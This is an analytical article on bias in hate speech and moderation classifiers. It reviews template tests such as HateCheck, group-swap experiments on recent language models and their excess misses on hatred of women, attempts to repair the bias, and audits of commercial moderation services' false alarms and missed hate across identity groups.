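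A missed label matters more when categories lead to different responses. If the classifier finds only violence in a prompt that also contains hate, a priority rule can't put hate first, and the prompt may never reach the reviewers who specialise in hate. It is worse when a suicidal user's message also demeans a group. If the classifier finds only the hate, even a rule that puts self-harm first won't show the user a helpline. GMP has no self-harm category, so it can't measure how often this happens.

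Missed labels also distort audits, especially if a classifier misses more of them for some groups. Suppose a service blocks 100 threats against people because of their race and 100 because of a disability. The violence classifier flags all 200, but the hate classifier flags 80 of the racist threats and only 30 of those against disabled people. Racist threats would then appear more than twice as common in the service's records as threats against disabled people.

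## Experiments that change only the group named

If a hate classifier catches most racist threats but few threats against disabled people, it may be treating the groups differently, or the threats against disabled people may be worded in ways that are harder to recognise. Researchers can separate these explanations by swapping the group named in a sentence, keeping the rest fixed, and comparing the verdicts. If a classifier flags "I hate Muslims" but passes "I hate women", the group's name must have made the difference.

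### Early measures of bias

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues proposed a simple measure of bias between groups. As *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) explains, they calculated a false-positive rate for comments containing each identity term, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and added up the distances from the overall rate:

Σ |overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate for term t|

If the overall false positive rate is 5% and the rates for three group terms are 20%, 6% and 2%, the absolute differences from the overall rate add up to 15 + 1 + 3 = 19 percentage points. False negatives are totaled the same way. Neither total shows which group is harmed, and both change with the classifier's threshold.

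Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, avoided the threshold by using AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They calculated it in three ways for each group:

| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Likely problem if low |
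|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | Confusion within the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) | Don't mention it | Mention it | False positives |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) | Mention it | Don't mention it | False negatives |

On template sentences containing the word "homosexual", an early version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It almost always scored attacks on gay people above harmless remarks about them, but more than half the time it also scored those harmless remarks above toxic sentences about others. Its scores for sentences containing the word were too high, which a separate threshold for those sentences could largely have fixed.

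*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader set of templates. The researchers interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate, then chose 29 kinds of sentence to test. Eighteen are hateful, such as threats, and 11 are harmless but resemble hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die". Most templates have seven versions, which name women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Five people labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped templates that caused disagreement, which left 3,728 sentences.

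They tested two commercial services and two classifiers built on BERT, an older language model. The BERT classifiers had the same design but were trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the share of sentences each system classified correctly.

| Group named | BERT, collection A | BERT, collection B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
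| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

One BERT classifier did worst on women and the other on disabled people, so the training data seem to matter more than the design. SiftNinja performed almost equally across groups, but only because it missed 91% of all hateful sentences. The table combines misses with false alarms, so it doesn't show whether a group got too little protection or too much moderation.

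HateCheck also tests whether classifiers can tell hate from harassment, because it counts personal abuse such as "You make me sick" as non-hateful. The BERT classifier trained on collection A correctly labeled only 28% of such sentences as non-hateful, compared with 85% for Perspective's identity-attack score.

### Newer models and hatred of women

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four language models from Chinese companies in September 2026. Each model labelled a sentence hateful or non-hateful and gave a short reason. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and non-hateful sentences labelled correctly. Perspective's score, calculated from its 2020 results, is 0.69.

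To compare groups, Wang and Song used only the 421 templates that exist in all seven versions, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not. For each template, they took the model's error on one group and subtracted its average error on the other six. The mean of these differences is the group's excess error:

excess error of group g = (1 ÷ N) × Σₜ [e(t, g) − (1 ÷ 6) × Σₕ e(t, h)]

N is the number of templates, and h runs over the six other groups. The error e(t, g) is 1 if the model misjudges template t when it names group g, and 0 otherwise. If a model misses "I have so much disdain for these [group]" only when the group is women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women and subtracts 1/6 from the sum for each other group. The researchers calculated misses and false alarms separately.

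| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with verdicts that depend on the group | Excess misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 points |

The most accurate model had the second-largest gap, and the least accurate model had the smallest. The gaps for DeepSeek and Hy4 were clearly larger than chance would produce. GLM's gap was small but also statistically distinguishable from zero, while MiniMax's was not. Hy4 had a further excess of 2.9 points for immigrants.

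The excess errors of the seven groups always add up to zero, so Hy4's high values for women and immigrants bring the average for the other five groups down to −2.2 points. This negative average doesn't mean that the model was unusually strict about any of them.

#### From group hatred to personal dislike

Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", which it classed as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It flagged the same sentence about trans people as "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group".

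Wang and Song looked for this contrast in templates where a model missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups. They found it in 22 of 30 such templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM. They used word patterns to classify the reasons, so the counts are approximate.

A model's stated reason may also differ from what produced its verdict, and another result suggests that it did here. All four models wrongly labelled 24 sentences of abuse against individuals or unprotected targets as hateful, including "You are human garbage". A model that consistently classified personal abuse as not hateful would have labelled that sentence correctly.

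The mistake matters most on services that separate hate from harassment. A service that blocks hate but only warns users about harassment might block "I really can't stand trans people like you" but only warn a user who writes the same sentence about women. Its records would also understate hatred of women. The models in the experiment had only two labels to choose from, so the results can't show how many of the missed sentences a harassment category would have caught.

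Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers wouldn't close the gap either. The models' average confidence in their wrong answers didn't vary systematically by group, so errors about women were no easier to find this way than errors about other groups.

#### Adding the definition

The researchers then repeated the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, but the excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM. None of these changes was statistically significant. Wang and Song conclude that the definition left the gap unchanged, which is too strong, because their margin of error for DeepSeek allows for a reduction of up to 4.1 points, nearly all of the original gap. Their results do show that a definition alone cannot be relied on to close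 the gap.

The definition also worsened results for immigrants. It includes national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model passed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". An operator who gives a policy-reading model a closed list should therefore test the groups the list leaves out, especially those that overlap with a listed characteristic.

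#### False alarms

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of this difference came from the choice of sentences. For only some groups, HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and these slurs caused most of GLM's false alarms about Black people. On the templates that all seven groups share, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points.

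That result rests on 96 templates, and the margin of error runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so a sizeable bias may remain. The reclaimed slurs also point to a real problem, because a Black user whose harmless message gets blocked is just as badly off whether the slur or the word "Black" triggered the filter.

MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences (16%) that quote hate to condemn it, but these errors were spread evenly across the groups. Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of the same kind of sentence in 2020.

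### Attempts at repair

#### Adding examples

An early version of OpenAI's 2022 classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues traced a similar error, on the phrase "all immigrants.", to their training data, which included sentences from HateCheck, a test designed to expose bias. The phrase appeared in 21 of those sentences, 17 of them hateful, so the classifier had probably learned to treat the phrase itself as a sign of hate.

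To address this, Markov and colleagues used the 69,000 synthetic examples that put groups and objects into the same sentence templates. Neither a group's name nor a negative word was then enough to predict hate, so the classifier had to learn the combination. AUPRC rose on hate but fell on graphic violence, from 0.165 to 0.093. The classifier still tended to give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual-content scores to text containing "her". They don't report error rates by group, so it is unknown how much the bias fell.

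Jigsaw had tried something similar with Perspective, adding harmless comments that contained frequently attacked identity terms to its training data. On templates with the word "homosexual", BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91. Borkan and colleagues then tested both versions on real comments that people had labelled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. The new version did better for most groups on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most examples. Across comments of all lengths, it performed about the same as the original. Results for Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples, didn't improve even on short comments.

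#### Predicting identity alongside toxicity

Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, trained one model to predict both whether a comment was toxic and which of nine identities it mentioned, such as Muslim or female. They hoped that learning to recognise identities as a separate task would stop the model from treating them as signs of toxicity.

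Jigsaw published the 1.8 million comments used for training. People had labelled the identities in only about 405,000 of them, so another model labelled the rest. F1 rose from 0.66 for the best ordinary models to 0.71. An average of the subgroup AUCs, weighted towards the lowest-scoring groups, rose from 0.9325 to 0.9407. BPSN AUC improved by about 5 to 7% for comments about gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people, which suggests fewer false alarms.

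But joint training may not account for all of the improvement. During training, Vaidya and colleagues also gave triple weight to harmless comments that mentioned an identity, which should reduce false alarms by itself. They didn't publish results for an otherwise identical model that had the weighting but no identity labels.

They trained a model with the same structure to predict kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, instead of identities. Its weighted average was 0.9317, no better than the ordinary models. This model is close to the design with one output head per category, so its result suggests that adding categories does little for fairness between groups. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) found a small benefit from the same kind of training. Average subgroup AUC rose by 0.14%, and false positives fell for six of nine groups.

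Later researchers tested related ideas instead of repeating the experiment with identity labels. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* reproduced several other repairs but not this one, and warned that identity labels are hard to collect at scale. *AngryBERT* (2021) combined detecting hate with predicting the target and the emotion expressed.

Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Same Same, But Different*, gave a shared model separate outputs for toxicity towards men and towards women. Training for such models usually counts "I hate men" as a non-toxic example for the output on women, which trains that output to treat "I hate" as harmless. Gupta and colleagues call this label contamination, and they avoided it by training each output only on comments about its own group.

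| Design | Recall, toxicity towards men | Recall, toxicity towards women |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| Shared model, usual training | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Shared model, relevant comments only | 28.7% | 31.2% |

Sharing a model did much worse than using separate models when the contaminated labels were included in training, and somewhat better when they were left out. Iris Content Guard used a similar precaution for missing category labels, and these results suggest how much it can matter. All three designs had an overall accuracy of about 86%, which hid the failure because a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 85%. The usual training also produced a gap of only 1.4 points between men and women, because the resulting classifier missed nearly everything about both.

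Even the best version missed more than two-thirds of toxic comments. Like group thresholds, it depends on knowing which group a comment is about, and in the experiment people supplied that information.

### From templates to real prompts

HateCheck's sentences average about 48 characters, while the texts in OpenAI's training data averaged 722. HateCheck's sentences are also statements and, like the GMP texts, don't resemble the way people usually phrase requests to a chatbot. HateCheck includes each template once for every group, but real users write some kinds of sentence far more often than others. Hy4's gap of 8.3 points could therefore be larger or smaller in a service's traffic.

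A good result on template sentences is only weak evidence that a classifier is unbiased. Borkan and colleagues found more bias in real comments than in template sentences, though the same groups tended to have the worst scores in both. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. Some classifiers may also score well because their training data included the test cases, since HateCheck is public and OpenAI trained on part of it.

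Researchers who use templates also assume that people express hatred of every group in the same way. Gupta and colleagues dispute this, noting that women receive more sexualised abuse. HateCheck leaves out misogynistic stereotypes and attacks on people for a combination of traits, such as being both Black and a woman. A classifier could score "I hate [group]" the same for all seven groups and still miss most of the abuse that one of them receives.

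Swapping the group named in a sentence can also change its emphasis. GLM interpreted "I really am just going to murder that woman" as exaggerated frustration with an individual, but the same sentence about a trans person as a hateful threat. The different interpretations are somewhat reasonable, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a stranger, but "that trans person" draws attention to the trait. This defence doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also passed.

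*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. It therefore doesn't test whether reclaimed slurs cause as many false alarms in those languages as in English.

An operator can make the test more like its own traffic by swapping the groups named in real prompts. Someone then has to check that each new prompt makes sense and should get the same label as the original. Some hateful prompts, such as a request for an essay denying the Holocaust, have no equivalent for other groups, so the operator also needs to audit its classifier on natural text.

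## Audits of moderation services in use

An outside auditor can test a commercial service without knowing how it works by sending it labelled texts and counting the errors. Researchers published three large audits of this kind in 2025, and two papers in 2026 dealt with reclaimed slurs. In the audits, errors depended on the group a text mentioned, but different services did best in different audits, largely because the audits measured different errors on different texts.

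### False alarms about nine groups

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) examined only false positives. The researchers sent about 568,000 texts from seven datasets to five services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Google's text moderation service, Perspective, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude with Anthropic's published sample moderation prompt. Almost 544,000 of the texts were short comments, posts and template sentences. The rest included OpenAI's public test set but were mostly summaries of films and television episodes, which the researchers chose because people use chatbots for creative writing.

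They tagged the texts that related to any of nine identity groups and calculated a ratio for each group:

false-positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false-positive rate for all texts

In the story collection, Claude wrongly flagged 24.7% of acceptable texts about men and about 8% of all acceptable texts. The published ratio of these rates is 2.96 rather than 3.1 because 8% is rounded. A ratio of 1 would mean that Claude wrongly flagged acceptable texts about men at the same rate as acceptable texts overall.

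| Texts about | OpenAI, comments | OpenAI, stories | Llama Guard, comments | Llama Guard, stories | Claude, comments | Claude, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.59 | 5.05 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| Women | 1.65 | 2.95 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| White people | 2.04 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.48 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| Christians | 1.23 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
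| Other religions | 2.19 | 4.35 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| False-positive rate, all texts | 20% | 3% | 20% | 6% | 60% | 8% |

All nine groups can have a ratio above 1 at once, as they do for OpenAI on stories, because the overall rate includes texts that aren't about any of them. The most consistent result is for religions other than Christianity, whose ratios in the table are all at least 1.8.

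A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean many false positives. For texts about men, OpenAI's ratio was three times as high on stories as on comments, but its false-positive rate was roughly 15% on stories and 32% on comments. On template sentences, OpenAI's ratio for LGBT people was 3.59, based on 79 false positives in about 7,400 acceptable sentences, or 1%.

The highest ratio in the table, 5.05 for men, is also the least convincing. OpenAI's test set makes up about 7% of the story collection but almost half of the texts about men. By the published counts, the endpoint wrongly flagged about 14% of acceptable texts in that set, so any group that appears there often will have a high ratio in the combined collection. On film plots alone, no group's ratio exceeded 1.64. The tagging makes the figure for men even less reliable, because a text in OpenAI's test set counted as being about men if it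 contained any of several common swear words.

The film tags have similar problems. The films about men came partly from lists of films about kings, princes and brothers, which tend to be violent. Most of the films about straight people came from a list of romantic comedies, and Claude unsurprisingly flagged few of them. The films about other religions included some about Satanism and Voodoo as well as Judaism, Islam and Buddhism. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences between groups to identity alone.

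### Different groups, different categories

The audit found that false alarms about different groups arise in different categories, which is its most important finding for choosing between one classifier and several. On the services that returned category results, acceptable texts about disability were more likely than other texts to be flagged as self-harm. Texts about LGBT people and straight people were flagged more often for sexual content. Texts about non-Christian religions were flagged more often for hate, or for violence and hate on Llama Guard, which combines the two. Proebsting and colleagues give these results only as charts, so the direction of the differences is more useful than their size.

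The overall ratio can hide such an error. Llama Guard wrongly flagged texts about disability less often than average in both collections, with ratios of 0.64 and 0.56, but its ratio for self-harm flags on those texts was high. An auditor who looked only at the safe/unsafe verdict would conclude that texts about disability were not wrongly flagged more often than others. A service that shows a helpline for every self-harm flag would still show it too often to people asking about disability.

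Fixing the hate classifier would therefore leave many of these false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 60 of 1,000 acceptable prompts about disability: 35 only for self-harm, 10 only for hate, 5 for both, and 10 for other reasons. If the operator eliminates every false hate flag, the filter still blocks 50. The 5 prompts with both flags stay blocked because the any-flag rule blocks them for the self-harm flag alone. A similar fix might help much more with prompts about Islam or Judaism. An operator needs to know which category causes the errors for each group before deciding what to retrain.

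The link between disability and self-harm needs careful interpretation because, where Proebsting and colleagues tagged texts by their vocabulary, the words for disability included "depression", "anxiety" and "disorder" as well as "deaf" and "wheelchair". A classifier might mistake a discussion of depression for self-harm but handle a question about wheelchair access correctly. They report that their word lists identified disability with 98% accuracy on hand-tagged comments. But only 1.2% of those comments concerned disability, so a method that tagged nothing would have been almost 99% accurate.

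### When a false alarm is a matter of opinion

For films and television, Proebsting and colleagues used age ratings as labels. In the main results, they counted any flag on a summary as an error if the film was rated suitable for 13-year-olds. Age ratings provide thousands of labels with little effort and reflect a standard that many people already accept, but a service may have stricter rules. For example, Claude flagged a summary that involves the murder of a call girl, with another call girl as the only witness. The operator of a homework service for young children might want to block that summary.

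The researchers read 50 false alarms or high-scoring acceptable texts from each service's story results and found violence as a theme in 29 of OpenAI's, 30 of Google's and 32 of Claude's. Some errors were harder to defend, such as Perspective's high score for a summary in which Peppa Pig and her brother dress up as their parents.

The datasets' labels also partly explain Claude's false-positive rate of 60% on comments. The sample prompt listed harmful misinformation and conspiracy theories as content to block, but the labels cover only toxicity, hate and offensive language. If Claude followed the prompt and blocked a conspiracy theory written in inoffensive language, the audit counted a false positive. Politics was a theme in 35 of the 50 comments that the researchers examined for Claude, and in 42 of the 50 for OpenAI. A narrower prompt might produce far fewer errors.

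### Missed hate and the words that trigger flags

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) counted missed hate as well as false alarms. They sent over five million queries to Perspective and services from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, using texts from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate, while SBIC and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, sarcasm or hints instead of slurs. ToxiGen is partly machine-generated. Each cell of the table gives the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate.

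| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
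| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

Implicit hate was much harder to catch. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and 75% of those in ToxiGen. OpenAI's lower reported miss rate on ToxiGen, 33.2%, is probably a mistake. Half of the texts were hateful, so that rate and the reported false positive rate of 5.6% would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the researchers report 70.3%. If the accuracy and the false positive rate are correct, OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful texts, slightly more than Amazon.

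Some of these misses come from the threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, higher than Amazon's 79%, yet Amazon caught about twice as much of the hate. Perspective evidently scored many hateful texts above acceptable ones but still below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

#### How identity terms mislead

To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues repeatedly hid words in texts that the services had misjudged and measured how the scores changed. On ToxiGen, words such as "gay" and "muslim" made OpenAI's service more likely to flag acceptable texts, while words such as "lucky" and "health" made it more likely to miss hateful ones. Changing only the group named in a sentence gave similar results, with the largest score increases for words such as "gay".

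A service that relies on words such as "gay" can block harmless remarks about gay people and still let through a sneer that avoids the word.

The researchers then read about 2,000 errors. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% to 27% of the false alarms, depending on the service. Counter-speech, in which someone criticises hate, often by quoting it, made up 6% to 9%. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech. If counter-speech is rare in the datasets, even 6% of the false alarms could mean that a service wrongly flags a large share of it.

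The same exercise suggests that some of the labels may be wrong. The two coders thought that 7% to 12% of each service's supposed misses weren't hateful, and they were unsure about another 12% to 18%. They also considered 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms hateful. When they worked separately, the coders agreed only moderately. Differences of a few percentage points between services therefore mean little.

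#### Results by group

Hartmann and colleagues mostly report AUC for individual groups, using samples in which half the texts were about the group and half came from the whole dataset. On Civil Comments, AUC ranged from 85% to 96% for Amazon, 86% to 98% for Perspective and 72% to 87% for OpenAI. All three did worst on texts about LGBT people. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's AUC for this group was 49%, no better than chance.

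The auditors conclude that services often miss hate against disabled people, yet OpenAI's AUC on ToxiGen was highest for that group, at 93%. Both results could be true if the service's usual threshold is too high for these texts. In that case, lowering the threshold would help disabled people more than retraining would.

Google's service had the most extreme result for any single group. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones. The researchers report false-positive rates of up to 99% for texts about Jewish and disabled people and urge Google to recalibrate the service.

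There may be a simpler explanation. Google's service also scores texts for topics that aren't harmful, including "religion & belief", "health" and "politics". Hartmann and colleagues list these among Google's hate speech sub-categories and used the highest score from the categories they selected. If they selected these topics, nearly any text about Judaism would get a high score for religion, and many texts about disability would get one for health. If both "Christian" and "Muslim" raise the score for religion, this would also explain why Google's scores showed no large bias when the researchers replaced one word with the other, a result that puzzled them.

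Proebsting and colleagues also used Google's highest category score and found that texts about non-Christian religions scored especially high for "religion & belief", a category that correctly describes their topic. An operator who blocked prompts based only on Google's harm categories might therefore see far fewer false alarms than either audit suggests.

### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, asked how often different systems agree about the same sentence. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences. Each combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a phrase, and most of the hateful sentences also included a call for hostility. They sent the sentences to the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, to Perspective, and to four general-purpose language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

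 The groups covered age, class, disability, education, gender, ideology, immigration status, occupation, race, religion, sexual orientation and special interests such as animal rights.

| Type of group | Average score for hateful sentences | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Race | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Class | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Education | 0.557 | 0.311 |
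| Special interests | 0.500 | 0.311 |

Scores were higher and more consistent for sexual orientation, race and gender than for class, education or interests. They were more consistent partly because scores close to the maximum of 1 have little room to differ. The lists for race and sexual orientation also contained slurs, which nearly every system scored highly.

Some of the remaining disagreement reflects policy. Hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.814 on OpenAI's endpoint, while those about "woke people" averaged 0.417. OpenAI's list of protected characteristics includes religion but not political opinion, so its written definition implies a lower hate score for the second group. On Mistral's endpoint, the averages were 0.970 and 0.943. Fasching and Lelkes treat such gaps as inconsistency. They are inconsistent for a user who moves between services, but they don't show that either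 classifier is failing to apply its own policy.

The systems also turned scores into decisions differently. OpenAI's endpoint flagged sentences scoring above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63. The general-purpose models, which gave both a score and a yes/no answer, had no fixed cut-off. Mistral Large tended to answer "yes" from about 0.4 for sentences about Christians, but only above 0.6 for sentences containing slurs against Black people. An operator who applies one threshold to such a model's scores will therefore sometimes contradict its yes/no answers.

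Most systems rarely raised false alarms on positive sentences without slurs. The exceptions were Perspective and Mistral's endpoint, whose scores averaged around 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but many operators would want to block praise for the Klan and might worry more about OpenAI's low score.

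### Reclaimed slurs

The systems' scores differed most on sentences that combine a slur with praise. When the slur was racial, Claude's scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Real reclaimed slurs are harder to judge than these templates because their meaning depends on who is speaking.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, used against Black people, gay people or women, and its judges belonged to a community that has reclaimed the word. The judges often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. Perspective's scores matched their judgements poorly. For two of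 the three slurs, the scores were closer to what people would report if the author were an outsider.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested newer systems on the same posts. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many, nearly always as hate, so the hate category is the right one to fix in this case. Every system agreed poorly with the majority of human judges. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly all the systems did worse than chance.

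Several problems weaken that last result as evidence against the classifiers. The judges themselves barely agreed about this slur, so a majority vote among five or six of them is a shaky standard. They had also been asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the classifiers received only the text, which doesn't include that information. WildGuard was at a further disadvantage because its developers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media posts. The results for OpenAI's moderation model are hard to interpret, since the paper reports written labels and explanations from a service that it also describes as returning scores.

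Chance and Chang also tried adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so an operator who made this change would probably miss more abuse. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, as the researchers used them, offered no comparable way to adjust the policy.

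### Which service does best

Perspective returns scores instead of flags, so Proebsting and colleagues divided the median score of acceptable texts about each group by the median for all acceptable texts. They single out Perspective for praise because its highest ratio for any group was only 1.58. But a filter blocks only the highest-scoring texts, and a median describes a typical one. When they measured OpenAI's endpoint both ways, the results conflicted. Acceptable stories about non-Christian religions had a median score 0.57 times the overall median, yet they were 4.35 times as likely to be flagged. Perspective's low ratios are therefore weak evidence that it would wrongly block fewer prompts about these groups.

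Hartmann and colleagues give stronger evidence that Perspective produces few false positives on some kinds of text, with rates of 3.3% on Civil Comments and 1.2% on ToxiGen. They also show that these low rates come with missed hate, which an audit of false positives alone can't detect.

The auditors favour Amazon and OpenAI, and the choice between them depends on the text. Amazon raised fewer false alarms and missed less hate than OpenAI on Civil Comments, but OpenAI did better on both measures on HateXplain. On SBIC, OpenAI raised fewer false alarms but missed twice as much hate, so the choice there depends on which error an operator considers worse.

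Hartmann and colleagues call OpenAI's moderation service the least biased when they swap the group named in a sentence, while Proebsting and colleagues found large ratios for several groups. The two audits agree much more closely when both use the same kind of template sentences. On those, Proebsting and colleagues found almost no false flags from OpenAI except on sentences about sexual orientation, and Hartmann and colleagues found that LGBT people fared worst on every service. OpenAI had trained an earlier classifier on similar templates, which may explain why its results look better on templates than on natural text.

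### Old versions and unfamiliar text

Hartmann and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2024. They list OpenAI's model as text-moderation-001, dated March 2023, and Google's as a version from August 2023 based on PaLM 2. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw didn't disclose their model versions. Hartmann and colleagues repeated the main experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but OpenAI has since replaced its model. Fasching and Lelkes tested the replacement, though only on generated sentences about hate.

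Two of the products also differ from the ones that Microsoft and AWS now document for language models. When audited, Azure Content Moderator had categories for sexual, offensive and profane text but none for hate. Amazon Comprehend is a separate service from Bedrock Guardrails. The newer products may not share the strengths or weaknesses of the older ones.

A bigger obstacle is that the three large audits, like HateCheck, relied mainly on texts that aren't real prompts to a chatbot. "Write a scene in which a boy is mocked for being deaf and his sister defends him" names a group and describes abuse, but the request is harmless. "Make this joke about my deaf colleague sound more professional" may be more harmful than its wording suggests. Tests on comments can't show how well a service handles either request.

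Overall false-positive rates were 3% to 8% on the story collection, which is probably the closest match to creative prompts, and 20% to 60% on comments. Rates across a whole chatbot service could be lower still, since many prompts are about recipes or computer code and mention no group. But users who often write about their religion or disability could get far more false alarms than average.
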